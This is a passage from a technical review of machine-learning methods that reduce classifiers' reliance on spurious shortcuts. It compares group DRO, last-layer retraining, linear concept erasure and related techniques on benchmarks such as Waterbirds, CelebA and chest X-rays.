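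These scores use groups defined by a single attribute, such as gender or background, without the label, which can hide a shortcut. About 78% of the Waterbirds test images show landbirds, so a model that got 99% of landbirds on land right but only 60% of waterbirds on land would still score 90% on land backgrounds. Another measure in the same study compares error rates across backgrounds separately for each type of bird, where 100 means equal rates. Standard training scored 66.5, group DRO 67.3 and resampling 90.9. Group DRO had hardly reduced the reliance on the background, as one would expect if its training groups also left out the label.

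In *Who Needs Labels?*, Gardès, Yi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned all the weights of a 306-million-parameter DINOv3 image model on four scientific datasets. They took their groups from existing records, such as the year of a satellite image, the camera that took a wildlife photograph or the cell line in a microscope image.

| Data | Measure | Standard fine-tuning | Group DRO | Frozen network with a small classifier |
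|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite images | Worst-group accuracy | 40.5 | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| Cell microscopy | F1 score | 52.6 | 52.6 | 42.2 |
| Chest X-rays | AUC | 80.7 | 80.0 | 75.9 |
| Wildlife photographs | F1 score | 43.4 | 26.1 | 51.4 |

Group DRO improved only the satellite result, and the frozen network came within 1.4 points of it there. On the wildlife photographs, group DRO did far worse than standard fine-tuning. A plausible reason is that individual cameras provide few images of many species, so the loss for each camera is a poor guide to what the model needs to learn. Group DRO also did worse with only 1% of the labels for the microscope images, where its F1 score was 25.7, compared with 29.3 for standard fine-tuning. The F1 score combines the share of predictions that are correct with the share of true cases that the model finds.

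The largest models in these comparisons are language models. In *STaR-DRO*, Fodeh, Puthiaraju and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama models with rank-16 LoRA adapters to label sentences in messages between patients and healthcare providers. The training set had 1,268 sentences, and the groups were the nine main labels, such as giving information or sharing a decision. The table shows F1 scores for these labels, with the paper's own modification of group DRO in the last column.

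| Model size | Standard fine-tuning | Group DRO | Modified group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 77.9 | 75.9 | 77.8 |
| 3 billion | 78.9 | 76.7 | 80.0 |
| 8 billion | 78.6 | 76.9 | 79.8 |
| 70 billion | 79.2 | 80.0 | 81.5 |

Ordinary group DRO helped only the largest model, and only slightly. The results for the 3-billion-parameter model show that the optimisation itself was working. Its average validation loss across the nine groups fell from 0.328 to 0.301, and it fell for both rare and frequent labels, yet the F1 score dropped by 2.1 points. The loss covers every token of the answer, including punctuation and quoted text, so it can fall even when the model chooses labels less accurately.

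This experiment tests whether group DRO handles uneven labels, not whether it removes a shortcut. The same is partly true of the study by Gardès and colleagues, because a camera or a year does not necessarily predict the label. Both results are compatible with the gains on Waterbirds and CelebA, but they show that a larger model does not make group DRO safe to apply to whatever groups are available.

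### Keeping the group weights stable

The group weights depend on losses estimated from small batches. A random batch of 128 Waterbirds images contains an average of 1.5 waterbirds on land, and 22% of batches contain none. The original algorithm avoids this by drawing equally from each group. Fodeh and colleagues used batches of three examples per processor with nine groups, so most groups were usually absent and the estimates must have been very noisy.

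Their modification smooths each group's loss over many batches and gives extra weight, up to a fixed limit, only to groups that are harder than the rest, leaving the others at their normal weight. Removing any one of these changes lowered the 3-billion-parameter model's F1 score. Regularisation still mattered, since raising the penalty on large model weights from 0.01 to 0.1 reduced the validation loss of all nine groups and narrowed the range across groups from 0.22–0.34 to 0.21–0.29.

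A simpler precaution is to delay the reweighting. Early in training, the classifier's predictions are almost random, so a few odd examples can determine which group looks hardest. *Breaking Spurious Correlations via Generative Randomization and Cross-Variant Self-Supervised Learning* (2026) therefore keeps the group weights equal for the first few passes through the data and starts the exponential updates once the classifier has stabilized.

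The weights can also collapse onto one group, as *Towards Fair and Robust Volumetric CT Classification* (2026) reports for large step sizes on small datasets. One of its groups, women with squamous cell carcinoma, had only five training scans. Its remedy is a penalty on the distance between the group weights and equal weights. If the strength of the penalty is $\beta$ and the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the best weights for fixed losses are

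$$q_g = \frac{\exp(L_g/\beta)}{\sum_{h}\exp(L_h/\beta)}$$

With $\beta = 1$ and the losses from the worked example, the third group's weight settles at 59% instead of continuing towards 100%. A very large $\beta$ gives upsampling by group, and a very small $\beta$ gives ordinary group DRO.

A group may also keep a high loss because some of its labels are wrong. Suppose that 10% of one group's labels are randomly flipped in a two-class task. A model that doesn't memorise the flipped labels can't reduce its average loss on that group below 0.325, which it reaches by assigning 90% probability to the true class. Group DRO keeps increasing the group's weight as long as the other groups have lower losses, even when no further improvement is possible. The other groups' losses can then rise to 0.325 without affecting the objective, because it depends only on the highest group loss.

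Recording the group weights during training makes such problems visible. If one group holds most of the weight for a long time while its validation loss stays flat, its labels are worth checking by hand before further tuning. It also helps to repeat the run with $\eta_q = 0$ and the same regularisation, which is upsampling by group. Comparing the two runs shows whether adjusting the weights during training improves on balancing the groups alone.

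## Retraining only the last layer

Deep feature reweighting (DFR) trains a network in the standard way and then replaces only the final linear classifier, whereas group DRO trains the whole network against the shortcut. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) proposed DFR in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* after finding that networks that rely on a shortcut have usually learned the task feature too.

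### The procedure

1. Fine-tune the network on all the training data in the standard way. This step needs no group labels.
2. Freeze the network and discard its last layer. For every example in a small held-out set with group labels, compute the feature vector $z_i$ that the discarded layer would have received.
3. Keep all the held-out examples from the smallest group and an equal number of random ones from each other group.
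4. Rescale the features to mean 0 and variance 1, and fit a new linear classifier to these $N$ examples:

$$\min_{w,b}\;\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ln\left(1+e^{-y_i(w^{\top}z_i+b)}\right)+\lambda\lVert w\rVert_1$$

5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 with ten random subsets and average the resulting weights.

The labels $y_i$ are $+1$ and $-1$. The last term is a penalty that adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes many of them to exactly zero. This penalty matters because the data are scarce. The smallest groups in the Waterbirds validation set have 133 images, so each fit uses 532 images to set weights for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50. The penalty strength $\lambda$ is the only setting to tune.

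Kirichenko and colleagues got worse results when they reused training images in step 3, probably because the network had already fitted those images almost perfectly.

### A worked example

Suppose the frozen network produces two features, each either $+1$ (waterbird) or $-1$ (landbird). The task feature $t$ comes from the bird and matches the label in 90% of images. The shortcut feature $s$ comes from the background and matches it in 95% of the training images. If the classes are equally common and the two features err independently, the best logistic classifier has the score

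$$t\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.10}+s\,\ln\frac{0.95}{0.05}=2.20\,t+2.94\,s$$

In a group-balanced set, the background matches the label only half the time. The weight on $s$ becomes $\ln(0.5/0.5)=0$, and the weight on $t$ stays at 2.20. A positive score means "waterbird":

| Waterbird image | $t$ | $s$ | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On water, clear bird | +1 | +1 | 5.14 | 2.20 |
| On water, unclear bird | −1 | +1 | 0.75 | −2.20 |
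| On land, clear bird | +1 | −1 | −0.75 | 2.20 |
| On land, unclear bird | −1 | −1 | −5.14 | −2.20 |

Before retraining, the classifier gets every image with a matching background right and every other image wrong, for an average of 95%. Afterwards, it gets 90% right in every group. Retraining has not made the bird feature more accurate, so 90% in every group is the most it can achieve here.

### Evidence that the task feature is already there

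DFR depends on the claim that standard training learns the task feature but gives it too little weight. To test this, Kirichenko and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on several versions of Waterbirds, then tested it on the same birds against plain grey backgrounds.

| Training images | Worst group, usual test images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
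| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without mismatched images recognised birds on grey backgrounds almost as well as the one trained only on grey backgrounds. Its score for a whole image was roughly the sum of its scores for the bird and the background. When the researchers trained a network to name the background instead, it relied on the bird, so the pattern doesn't depend on networks favouring backgrounds in particular.

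These networks were pretrained on ImageNet, which could have supplied the bird features. The team therefore trained small networks from scratch on stacked images like those of Shah and colleagues, with a digit on top as the shortcut. When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of training images, a linear classifier on the frozen features recognised the lower image nearly as well as a network trained without digits. When the digit always matched the label, with cars and trucks as the lower images, the features were only about as useful as those of a network trained on digits alone, which gave 61.4% accuracy.

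On the usual benchmarks, DFR came close to group DRO or beat it:

| Dataset | Worst group, standard | Worst group, DFR | Worst group, group DRO | Average, standard | Average, DFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 74.9% | 92.9% | 91.4% | 98.1% | 94.2% |
| CelebA | 46.9% | 88.3% | 88.9% | 95.3% | 91.3% |
| MultiNLI | 65.9% | 74.7% | 77.7% | 82.8% | 82.1% |
| CivilComments | 55.6% | 70.1% | 69.9% | 92.1% | 87.2% |

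Group DRO needed group labels for the whole training set, whereas DFR needed them only for the validation set. But DFR also trained on the validation set, which most earlier methods had used only for tuning.

Izmailov, Kirichenko and colleagues (2022), in *On Feature Learning in the Presence of Spurious Correlations*, found that group DRO did not keep its lead over standard training once the last layer of each model was refit in the same way. On Waterbirds, standard training scored 68.8% and group DRO 90.6% before the refit, and 91.1% and 90.0% after it. Across six datasets, no method that reweights groups or classes beat standard training by more than one or two points after the refit. Better features should have preserved group DRO's lead, so on these datasets it mostly improved the last layer.

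The same seems to hold for regularisation. On CelebA, training without a penalty on large weights gave the lowest worst-group accuracy before the last layer was retrained and the highest afterwards.

### What pretraining contributes

Izmailov and colleagues also fitted last layers to networks that had never been trained on the target data. An ImageNet-pretrained ResNet-50 reached 88.2% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds this way, against 92.9% with fine-tuning. For a ConvNeXt Large network pretrained on the larger ImageNet-22k, fine-tuning made almost no difference (94.0% and 94.3%). ImageNet-22k has many of the Waterbirds species among its classes, so the network had already learned the task feature in pretraining. Izmailov and colleagues therefore advise against using Waterbirds as the main test of feature learning.

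Fine-tuning helped more on other datasets. It raised the best result on CelebA from 88.3% to 92.2%, and also improved performance on satellite images and chest X-rays. Networks that started from random weights did poorly on Waterbirds and the satellite images. In *Deep Attention Reweighting*, Chew and Wang (2026) also trained a ResNet-18 from scratch on Waterbirds. Its accuracy on birds with the wrong background was 67.4%, and DFR raised it only to 73.3%, below group DRO's 76.7%.

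On Waterbirds, CelebA and the satellite images, the models with the highest average accuracy before the refit tended to have the highest worst-group accuracy after it. Someone who plans to use DFR can therefore shortlist pretrained models by average accuracy. The chest X-rays were an exception, and the refit often brought little improvement there.

### Does the new classifier still use the shortcut?

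A classifier can score well on every group and still rely on the shortcut. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested for this using Waterbirds and ISIC Skin, a collection of skin-lesion photographs labelled benign or malignant. In the ISIC training images, 46% of the benign cases show a coloured patch stuck to the skin, and none of the malignant ones do. The researchers added the missing group to the validation and test sets by pasting patches onto malignant images.

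| ISIC group | Standard training | DFR |
|---|---|---|
| Benign, no patch | 94.3% | 77.7% |
| Benign, with patch | 100.0% | 95.8% |
| Malignant, no patch | 64.4% | 85.8% |
| Malignant, pasted patch | 65.0% | 98.6% |

Le and colleagues report a 21-point gain for the group that had the lowest accuracy before retraining. After retraining, a different group, benign lesions without a patch, had the lowest accuracy, so worst-group accuracy in the usual sense rose by 13 points.

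The table is also odd evidence of a shortcut, because before retraining, a pasted patch did not make the network any more likely to call a malignant lesion benign. Benign training images outnumber malignant ones by 7.5 to 1, so much of the gain from retraining may come from balancing the classes. After retraining, patches made lesions of both classes easier to classify. Perhaps pasted patches look different from real ones, and the new classifier uses the difference.

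The main evidence in the study comes from inside the network. DFR set 96% of the last-layer weights to zero on ISIC and 65% on Waterbirds. To see what the remaining weights respond to, the researchers drew class activation maps, which add up the network's final feature maps $A_k$ at each position $p$, multiplied by their last-layer weights:

$$M(p)=\sum_k w_k A_k(p)$$

After retraining, the maps were stronger on the lesion, but in some images they still highlighted the patch. Individual neurons (one per feature map) fell into three kinds. DFR kept those that responded only to the lesion and removed those that responded to patches or image edges. It also kept some of a mixed kind, which responded to the lesion when there was no patch but to the patch when there was one.

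Le and colleagues show selected images, don't count how often this happened, and caution that activation maps may be inaccurate. Mixed neurons don't prove that the classifier relies on the shortcut $s$ either, because it can weight them so that $s$ cancels. If one neuron computes $t+s$ and another $t+2s$, twice the first minus the second is $t$.

Chew and Wang measured the reliance directly, again using stacked images, with a digit as the shortcut and an object photograph as the task feature. They replaced one half of an image with the same half of another image and recorded how much the network's output changed. The object accounted for 69.9% of the total change after standard training, 81.6% after DFR and 95.6% for a network trained on data without the shortcut. DFR therefore removed a little under half of the excess reliance on the digit.

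They blame global average pooling, the step in which many image networks average each feature map over all $P$ positions:

$$h_k=\frac{1}{P}\sum_{p}A_k(p)$$

Within one map, some positions responded to the digit and others to the object. Averaging merges these responses before they reach the last layer, so that layer cannot weight them separately. When Chew and Wang replaced the plain average with learned weights for each position, trained along with the last layer, the object's share rose to 95.2%. Accuracy on images with a misleading digit rose from 75.6% with DFR to 79.0%. The gain on Waterbirds was only 1.3 points, and on coloured digits, where colour and shape occupy the same pixels, the change made little difference.

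### Working with few group labels

DFR doesn't need a perfectly balanced set. In *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations*, LaBonte, Muthukumar and Kumar (2023) varied the amount of worst-group data while keeping the total constant. On CelebA, for example, they went from 92 images per group to 23 of blond men and 161 of blond women. Averaged over four datasets, the first quarter of the worst-group data gave 67% of the improvement over standard training.

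They then tried sets with no group labels at all:

| Data for the last layer | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | MultiNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unbalanced | 88.0% | 41.9% | 57.6% | 64.6% |
| Balanced by class | 92.6% | 73.7% | 80.4% | 64.7% |
| Chosen by disagreement | 93.0% | 83.9% | 79.1% | 70.7% |
| Balanced by group (DFR) | 92.4% | 87.0% | 81.8% | 70.8% |

SELF, in the third row, selects the held-out examples on which the final model and an early-stopped version disagree most, then adjusts the existing last layer using class labels for only those examples. It needed under 3% of the held-out class labels, sometimes as few as 20 labels, though tuning still used some group labels. Randomly chosen examples did nearly as well on CelebA (80.2%, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points), so the selection may matter less than the table suggests.

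LaBonte and colleagues reported a more surprising result, which they called a "free lunch". They trained a model on 95% of the data and refitted its last layer on the other 5%, balancing the classes in both steps. Worst-group accuracy was up to 17 percentage points higher than with class-balanced training on all the data, even though the 5% had the same group imbalance as the rest.

Hill and colleagues later set the ratio of minority to majority examples separately for each stage and found that retraining helped only when the held-out set was better balanced than the training set. The "free lunch" came largely from a weak baseline, since training the whole network with class-balanced upsampling collapses on CelebA and CivilComments. Refitting a linear layer avoids that collapse and so recovers the lost accuracy. *Group Robustness under the Microscope* (Zhang, 2025), a Georgia Tech master's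 thesis from the same project that also covers the work on class balancing, reaches the same conclusion. Holding out data with the same imbalance is therefore not a defence by itself.

The held-out set can also come from the training distribution if its examples are reweighted. *Simple and Fast Group Robustness by Automatic Feature Reweighting* (2023) weights each example in proportion to $\beta_y e^{-\gamma \hat p}$, where $\hat p$ is the probability that the first model gave the correct label and $\beta_y$ balances the classes. With $\gamma=4$, an example with $\hat p = 0.1$ counts about 25 times as much as one in the same class with $\hat p = 0.9$. Refitting the last layer takes less than a minute once the features are stored.

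### When the group labels are wrong

Even a small error rate in the shortcut annotations can do a lot of damage. Suppose 50 of 1,000 held-out images have a mismatched background, and 5% of the background labels are wrong. About 48 of the 50 are still labeled "mismatched", but so are about 48 of the other 950. Half of the images labeled "mismatched" therefore have matching backgrounds, and after balancing, only about 25% of the set is mismatched instead of 50%.

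In the worked example, the weight on the background would then be 1.09 instead of zero. With 20% wrong labels it would be 2.27, more than the bird's 2.20, so the classifier would again get every mismatched image wrong.

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, prove for a simplified model that subsetting and upweighting lose accuracy equally as noise in the group labels grows, and that both match standard training when the labels are random. Their alternative, RAD-UW, doesn't use group labels. It fits a linear classifier to the frozen features with a very strong penalty, so that the classifier keeps few features, presumably the shortcut. It then fits a second classifier, giving more weight to the examples the first one got wrong, much as JTT does.

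On CelebA, RAD-UW reached about 83.5% and beat the methods that use group labels when 10% of those labels were wrong. On MultiNLI, it matched them when 5% were wrong. Label noise hardly mattered on Waterbirds, because its validation set pairs each bird type evenly with land and water backgrounds. RAD-UW still needed a clean group-labelled set for tuning. Penalizing the squares of the first classifier's weights instead of their absolute values lowered its CelebA score to 68.4%.

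### When to use it

DFR suits someone who has a strong pretrained network, knows the shortcut, and can label it carefully in a few hundred held-out examples. Several dozen of these should come from the smallest group, with more set aside for testing. Refitting the last layer takes little compute, so it makes sense to try DFR before group DRO. However, a good result on one dataset may not carry over to another. DFR's rank among defences differs greatly between Waterbirds and NICO++, a dataset of objects in varied surroundings.

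DFR cannot work when the frozen features don't separate the task signal from the shortcut. If the network in the worked example produced only the sum $t+s$, a clear waterbird on land and a clear landbird on water would both have the value 0, and no choice of weight could separate them. Something close to this happens when the shortcut perfectly predicts the label in training and the task is much harder to learn than the shortcut.

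The features can also contain too little information about the task. Kirichenko and colleagues tried to make an ImageNet network classify by shape instead of texture, using images with altered textures. Retraining the last layer raised the share of shape-based decisions from 21.4% to 34.0%, while training the whole network on the same images gave 81.4%.

The symptom is that worst-group accuracy stays low on fresh data no matter how many balanced examples one adds. Using a better pretrained network or retraining some of the earlier layers might fix this.

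Even when DFR succeeds, the shortcut remains in the features. Izmailov and colleagues fine-tuned a model on Waterbirds in the standard way, then trained a linear classifier on its features that identified the background with 91.4% worst-group accuracy. Later refitting the last layer on unbalanced data can make the model rely on the shortcut again.

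## Making representations insensitive to the shortcut

Last-layer retraining leaves the shortcut in the network's features. Feature filtering tries to remove the shortcut from those features, or to train the network so that its output is insensitive to the shortcut. Some filters edit the representations after training, while others add a penalty or an extra gradient step during fine-tuning.

### Subtracting a direction

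The simplest filter assumes that the network encodes the shortcut along one direction $v$ in feature space. To estimate it, one can average the representations of all images with water backgrounds, do the same for land, and take the difference. The filter then subtracts each representation's component along that direction:

$$z' = z - \frac{v^{\top}z}{v^{\top}v}\,v$$

Suppose the representation has two dimensions. The background contributes $s\,(1, 0)$ and the bird contributes $t\,(0.6, 0.8)$, where $s$ is $+1$ for water and $-1$ for land, and $t$ is $+1$ for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. Removing the direction $(1, 0)$ gives:

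| Image | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | (1.6, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Waterbird on land | (−0.4, 0.8) | (0, 0.8) |
| Landbird on water | (0.4, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |
| Landbird on land | (−1.6, −0.8) | (0, −0.8) |

The background no longer has any effect. But the two directions overlap, so the subtraction also shortened the bird's contribution from 1 to 0.8. If every direction also contains random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8, the accuracy of the best classifier for birds against a fixed background drops from 89% to 84%.

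Overlap can also come from how the direction is estimated, even if the network keeps bird and background separate. Suppose the representation is $(s, t)$, where $s$ is 1 for water and $-1$ for land, and $t$ is 1 for a waterbird and $-1$ for a landbird. If the two bird types are equally common and the background matches the bird in 95% of images, the average image on water is $(1, 0.9)$ and the average image on land is $(-1, -0.9)$. The difference between these averages gives an estimated background direction that contains almost as much bird as background. Removing that direction leaves a single number proportional to $t - 0.9s$, which is 0.1 for a waterbird on water and 1.9 for a waterbird on land.

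Comparing backgrounds within one bird type avoids this. Waterbirds average $(1, 1)$ on water and $(-1, 1)$ on land, so the difference lies along $(1, 0)$, and subtracting it leaves $t$ intact. With the same noise as before, the accuracies are:

| Direction removed | Matching background | Mismatched background |
|---|---|---|
| All water images minus all land images | 54% | 96% |
| Water minus land within one bird type | 89% | 89% |

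The first filter has reversed the shortcut, so birds on their usual background are now harder to classify. Estimating the direction on group-balanced data would work as well as comparing images within a bird type. Both methods need minority images, though, and an average over 56 waterbirds on land is a noisy estimate with 2,048 features.

### Closed-form erasure

Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023), in *LEACE*, derived the smallest edit, in mean squared distance, that hides a concept from every linear classifier:

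$$z' = z - \Sigma^{1/2} P\, \Sigma^{-1/2}(z-\mu)$$

Here $\mu$ is the average representation and $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Read from right to left, the formula centres the representation, rescales it so that all directions have equal variance, uses the projection $P$ to keep only the part that correlates with the concept, undoes the rescaling and subtracts the result from the original representation. For a yes-or-no concept, this removes one direction, and it requires no gradient-based training.

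The guarantee follows from an equivalence. Under any convex loss, linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess at the concept exactly when examples with and without the concept have the same average representation. Equal means are enough because replacing each example's representation with its group's mean never increases a linear classifier's average loss. If the two means are equal, every example then has the same representation, so the classifier can only make a constant guess.

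Belrose and colleagues tested this on short biographies, erasing gender from BERT's representations and predicting each person's profession. Accuracy fell from 79.3% to 77.3%, and the typical gap between women and men in how often the classifier recognised their profession fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Refitting the linear classifier on the erased representations raised accuracy to 78.1%, but it also raised the gap to 0.158. This restored about two thirds of the bias that erasure had removed, even though no linear classifier could predict gender from the erased representations across the whole dataset.

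LEACE's guarantee also doesn't cover nonlinear classifiers. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied LEACE to four image models and 85 pairs of CelebA attributes. A linear classifier for the erased attribute had an AUC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser and 0.54 to 0.55 on new images, but a small neural network reached 0.86 to 0.90. Nonlinear layers may therefore recover a shortcut that was erased earlier in the network. The guarantee is most useful for features that feed directly into a final linear classifier.

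### When removal damages the task

Before LEACE, a common technique was iterative nullspace projection (INLP). It trains a linear classifier, called a probe, to predict the concept, removes the direction the probe uses, and repeats until no probe succeeds. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, argue that the probe does not reliably identify what should be removed.

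Their proof assumes conditions that favour the probe. The representation keeps task features and concept features separate, and the concept features alone predict the concept perfectly. A maximum-margin probe still puts weight on the task features if they agree with the concept on the examples closest to its boundary. If both features equal 1 for such an example, a probe that uses only the concept feature puts it at a distance of 1 from the boundary, while one that uses both equally puts it at 1.41. Removing the probe's direction then mixes the two kinds of feature, and repeating this enough times can erase the whole representation.

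Kumar and colleagues started with classifiers that did not use the concept at all, so a sound removal method should have left them unchanged. On MultiNLI, with negation words as the concept, INLP reduced the classifier to random guessing whenever the concept and the label were correlated. Stopping early did not solve the problem. On synthetic text where the concept and label agreed in 80% of examples, accuracy began to fall after several rounds of removal, and by then INLP had made the classifier depend on the concept, so that changing the concept shifted the predicted probability by about 25 percentage points.

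They found similar problems with adversarial removal, which trains the network to perform the task while making a probe for the shortcut fail. It reduced but did not eliminate reliance on negation in MultiNLI, and it produced no significant reduction on two Twitter datasets.

LEACE partly addresses these problems. It does not depend on a trained probe, and it removes far less of the representation. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions over 20 rounds without fully hiding the concept, whereas LEACE removed 17. But LEACE can still remove the wrong direction. In the example with the representation $(s, t)$, it removes the same slanted direction $(1, 0.9)$, because the representation correlates with the background along that direction.

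The goal itself causes the difficulty. In that example, a perfect bird detector would guess the background correctly in 95% of the training images, so if no linear classifier can predict the background from a representation, none can detect birds perfectly from it either. He and colleagues prove a general version for two-valued labels and concepts that are associated. A representation can keep linear classifiers from predicting the concept over the whole dataset or within each class, but if it does both, it loses all linear information about the label. This probably also explains why gender could remain detectable among people with the same profession in the biographies.

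Chest X-rays show how large the cost can be. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors use to treat the condition. In the dataset, 88% of the images with a tube show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without. He and colleagues compared LEACE with their own variant, which removes only the directions that correlate with the tube within each diagnosis. All figures are AUCs:

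| Test | Original features | LEACE | Within-class variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, small neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

After LEACE, the linear classifier detected treated cases less reliably than untreated ones, the same reversal as in the two-dimensional example. The variant avoided most of the loss and, among cases with the same diagnosis, hid the tube about as well as LEACE did. On the CelebA pairs, where most associations are weak, the two methods differed little. The study concerns privacy and does not report worst-group accuracy, so it supports the within-class approach to shortcuts only indirectly.

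In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) propose SPLICE, which removes the same direction as LEACE but chooses the rest of the projection so that the features keep their covariance with the task label. They applied it to Llama language models to reduce occupational stereotypes (a plumber is "he") while keeping factual gender (a waitress is "she"). In Llama 3 8B, one unit of stereotype score multiplied the odds of "he" by 3.98 before the edit and by 0.82 after it, where 1 means no effect. SPLICE lowered the factor for factual gender from 19.0 to 13.4, while LEACE lowered it to 7.7. In two Llama 2 models, SPLICE raised this factor by more than half, so it doesn't always leave the factual signal unchanged.

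Refitting the last layer without regularisation, however, removes SPLICE's advantage. Holstege, Ravfogel and Wouters prove that any two projections that remove the same directions then give identical predictions, because the new classifier can undo any other difference between them. On the X-rays, He and colleagues found that refitted linear classifiers differed by at most 0.009 between SPLICE and LEACE. SPLICE is therefore useful when the last layer stays frozen, as it usually does in a language model, or when the refit includes a strong penalty.

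The safest way to use linear removal against a shortcut is to estimate the shortcut's direction within classes or on balanced data. Kumar and colleagues also suggest an easy check, applying the filter to a classifier trained on data where the shortcut is constant. If that classifier gets worse or begins to respond to the shortcut, the filter is removing the wrong thing.

### Projections and penalties from explainable AI

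The ClArC methods (for Class Artifact Compensation) also start from a concept direction, which they estimate from the activations of images with and without an artefact such as a watermark. P-ClArC projects the artefact out of a chosen layer. With $v$ scaled to length 1, it computes

$$z' = z - v v^{\top}(z - \bar z_{\text{clean}})$$

where $\bar z_{\text{clean}}$ is the average over images without the artefact. Every image then has the artefact component of a typical clean image, and the network's weights do not change.

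RR-ClArC fine-tunes the network with an extra penalty, in essence

$$\lambda\,\big(v^{\top}\nabla_{z} f(z)\big)^2$$

in which $f$ is the model's output and the gradient measures how much the output changes when the representation moves slightly along $v$. The artefact can stay in the representation as long as the later layers learn to ignore it. This costs more computation than P-ClArC but gives the network a chance to rebuild its decision around the task features. Both methods depend on the quality of $v$, and if it comes from a linear probe, the criticism by Kumar and colleagues applies. Delzer and Bender included both in their comparison, where methods from explainable AI generally did better than group DRO and last-layer retraining.

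### Regularising the group averages

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness*, build the within-class comparison into training. Their method, SCER, computes the average representation of each group. Differences between backgrounds within a bird type give a shortcut direction $\Delta_{\text{spur}}$, and differences between bird types on the same background give a task direction $\Delta_{\text{core}}$. The training loss is

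$$L_{\text{worst group}} + \lambda_{\text{spur}} L_{\text{spur}} - \lambda_{\text{core}} L_{\text{core}}$$

where each of the last two terms multiplies the length of a direction by its correlation with the classifier's weights. Training can lower the loss by shrinking the difference between backgrounds or by turning the classifier away from it.

In a simplified model, Park and colleagues show that the worst group's error rate is $\Phi\big(\tfrac12 L_{\text{spur}} - \tfrac12 L_{\text{core}}\big)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, $L_{\text{spur}}$ is the shortcut term and $L_{\text{core}}$ is the task term. With a shortcut term of 1 and a task term of 2, the error rate is 31%. Reducing the shortcut term to zero lowers it to 16%.

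SCER reached a worst-group accuracy of 91.2% on Waterbirds, 91.4% on CelebA, 74.0% on CivilComments and 76.8% on MultiNLI. The group DRO baseline for Waterbirds was only 78.6%, a figure taken from an earlier benchmark, whereas Sagawa and colleagues had reported 91.4% for group DRO in 2019. Most of SCER's lead on that dataset therefore comes from the low baseline. An ablation on coloured digits is more informative, because SCER without its two extra terms is group DRO. When the colour matched the label in 95% of training images, the extra terms raised worst-group accuracy from 70.7% to 72.8%. At 99%, they raised it from 38.7% to 56.0%, so they seem to matter most when minority examples are very scarce.

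### Pairs that differ only in the shortcut

Kumar and colleagues recommended a different source of information, namely pairs of inputs that are identical except for the shortcut. Surner, Khelil and Bothmann (2025), in *Invariance Pair Guidance*, use a small number of such pairs to correct the network as it trains. For Waterbirds, they paste the same bird onto both backgrounds. Each training step then has two updates:

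1. A corrective update reduces the difference between the two members of each pair. It compares their features after multiplying each one by its last-layer weights, so differences that would not affect the prediction count for little. A second term keeps different classes apart, since otherwise the network could satisfy the first by representing every image identically.
2. An ordinary update reduces the classification loss. If the share of pairs with conflicting predictions is at or above a threshold $\tau$, the method rescales this gradient to a fraction $\alpha$ of the corrective gradient's length.

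For example, if both settings are 0.1 and the predictions conflict in 3 of 10 pairs, the ordinary gradient would be a tenth as long as the corrective one.

On a version of Waterbirds in which every training bird matches its background, the method reached 86.3% worst-group accuracy with 124 pairs and 83.9% with 40. Standard training reached 37.9%, and the best earlier method in the comparison, which uses text to guide the network's attention, reached 56.7%. In the reverse task, where the background is the label and the bird is the shortcut, the method reached 86.7%.

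These pairs contain images from both missing groups, made in the same way as the test images, so part of the gain may come from having those images rather than from the corrective gradient. On coloured digits, however, the method reached 72.8% accuracy, against 69.3% for an earlier method that uses pairs to find a linear subspace and project it out. A quarter of the labels in that dataset are deliberately wrong, so the best possible score is 75%.

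Good pairs are harder to make for CelebA. Surner and colleagues used an image generator to change each person's gender while keeping the hair colour, but the edits also altered other features and left artefacts. Worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.7% (with a standard deviation of 8.1 points between runs), but remained below the figures reported for JTT (81.1%) and group DRO (88.9%). The method took about three times as long as standard training, although smaller batches of pairs could halve that with similar accuracy.

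### Steering with text and concepts

Models such as CLIP let people describe a shortcut in words. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) first showed in *StarFT* why this might be needed. Fine-tuning CLIP on ImageNet, a large general image dataset, lowered its accuracy on the two minority groups of Waterbirds by 4.4 and 4.9 points, while accuracy on the majority groups rose slightly. The model had come to rely more on backgrounds, even though the fine-tuning data included no Waterbirds images.

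StarFT uses a language model to list likely shortcuts, such as backgrounds and textures, and adds them to the captions, as in "a photo of a dog in the mountains". During fine-tuning, a penalty keeps the model's scores for these captions close to the original CLIP's, so that fine-tuning does not strengthen the model's response to mountains. The penalty leaves out captions with the correct class, because the original model may be wrong about those.

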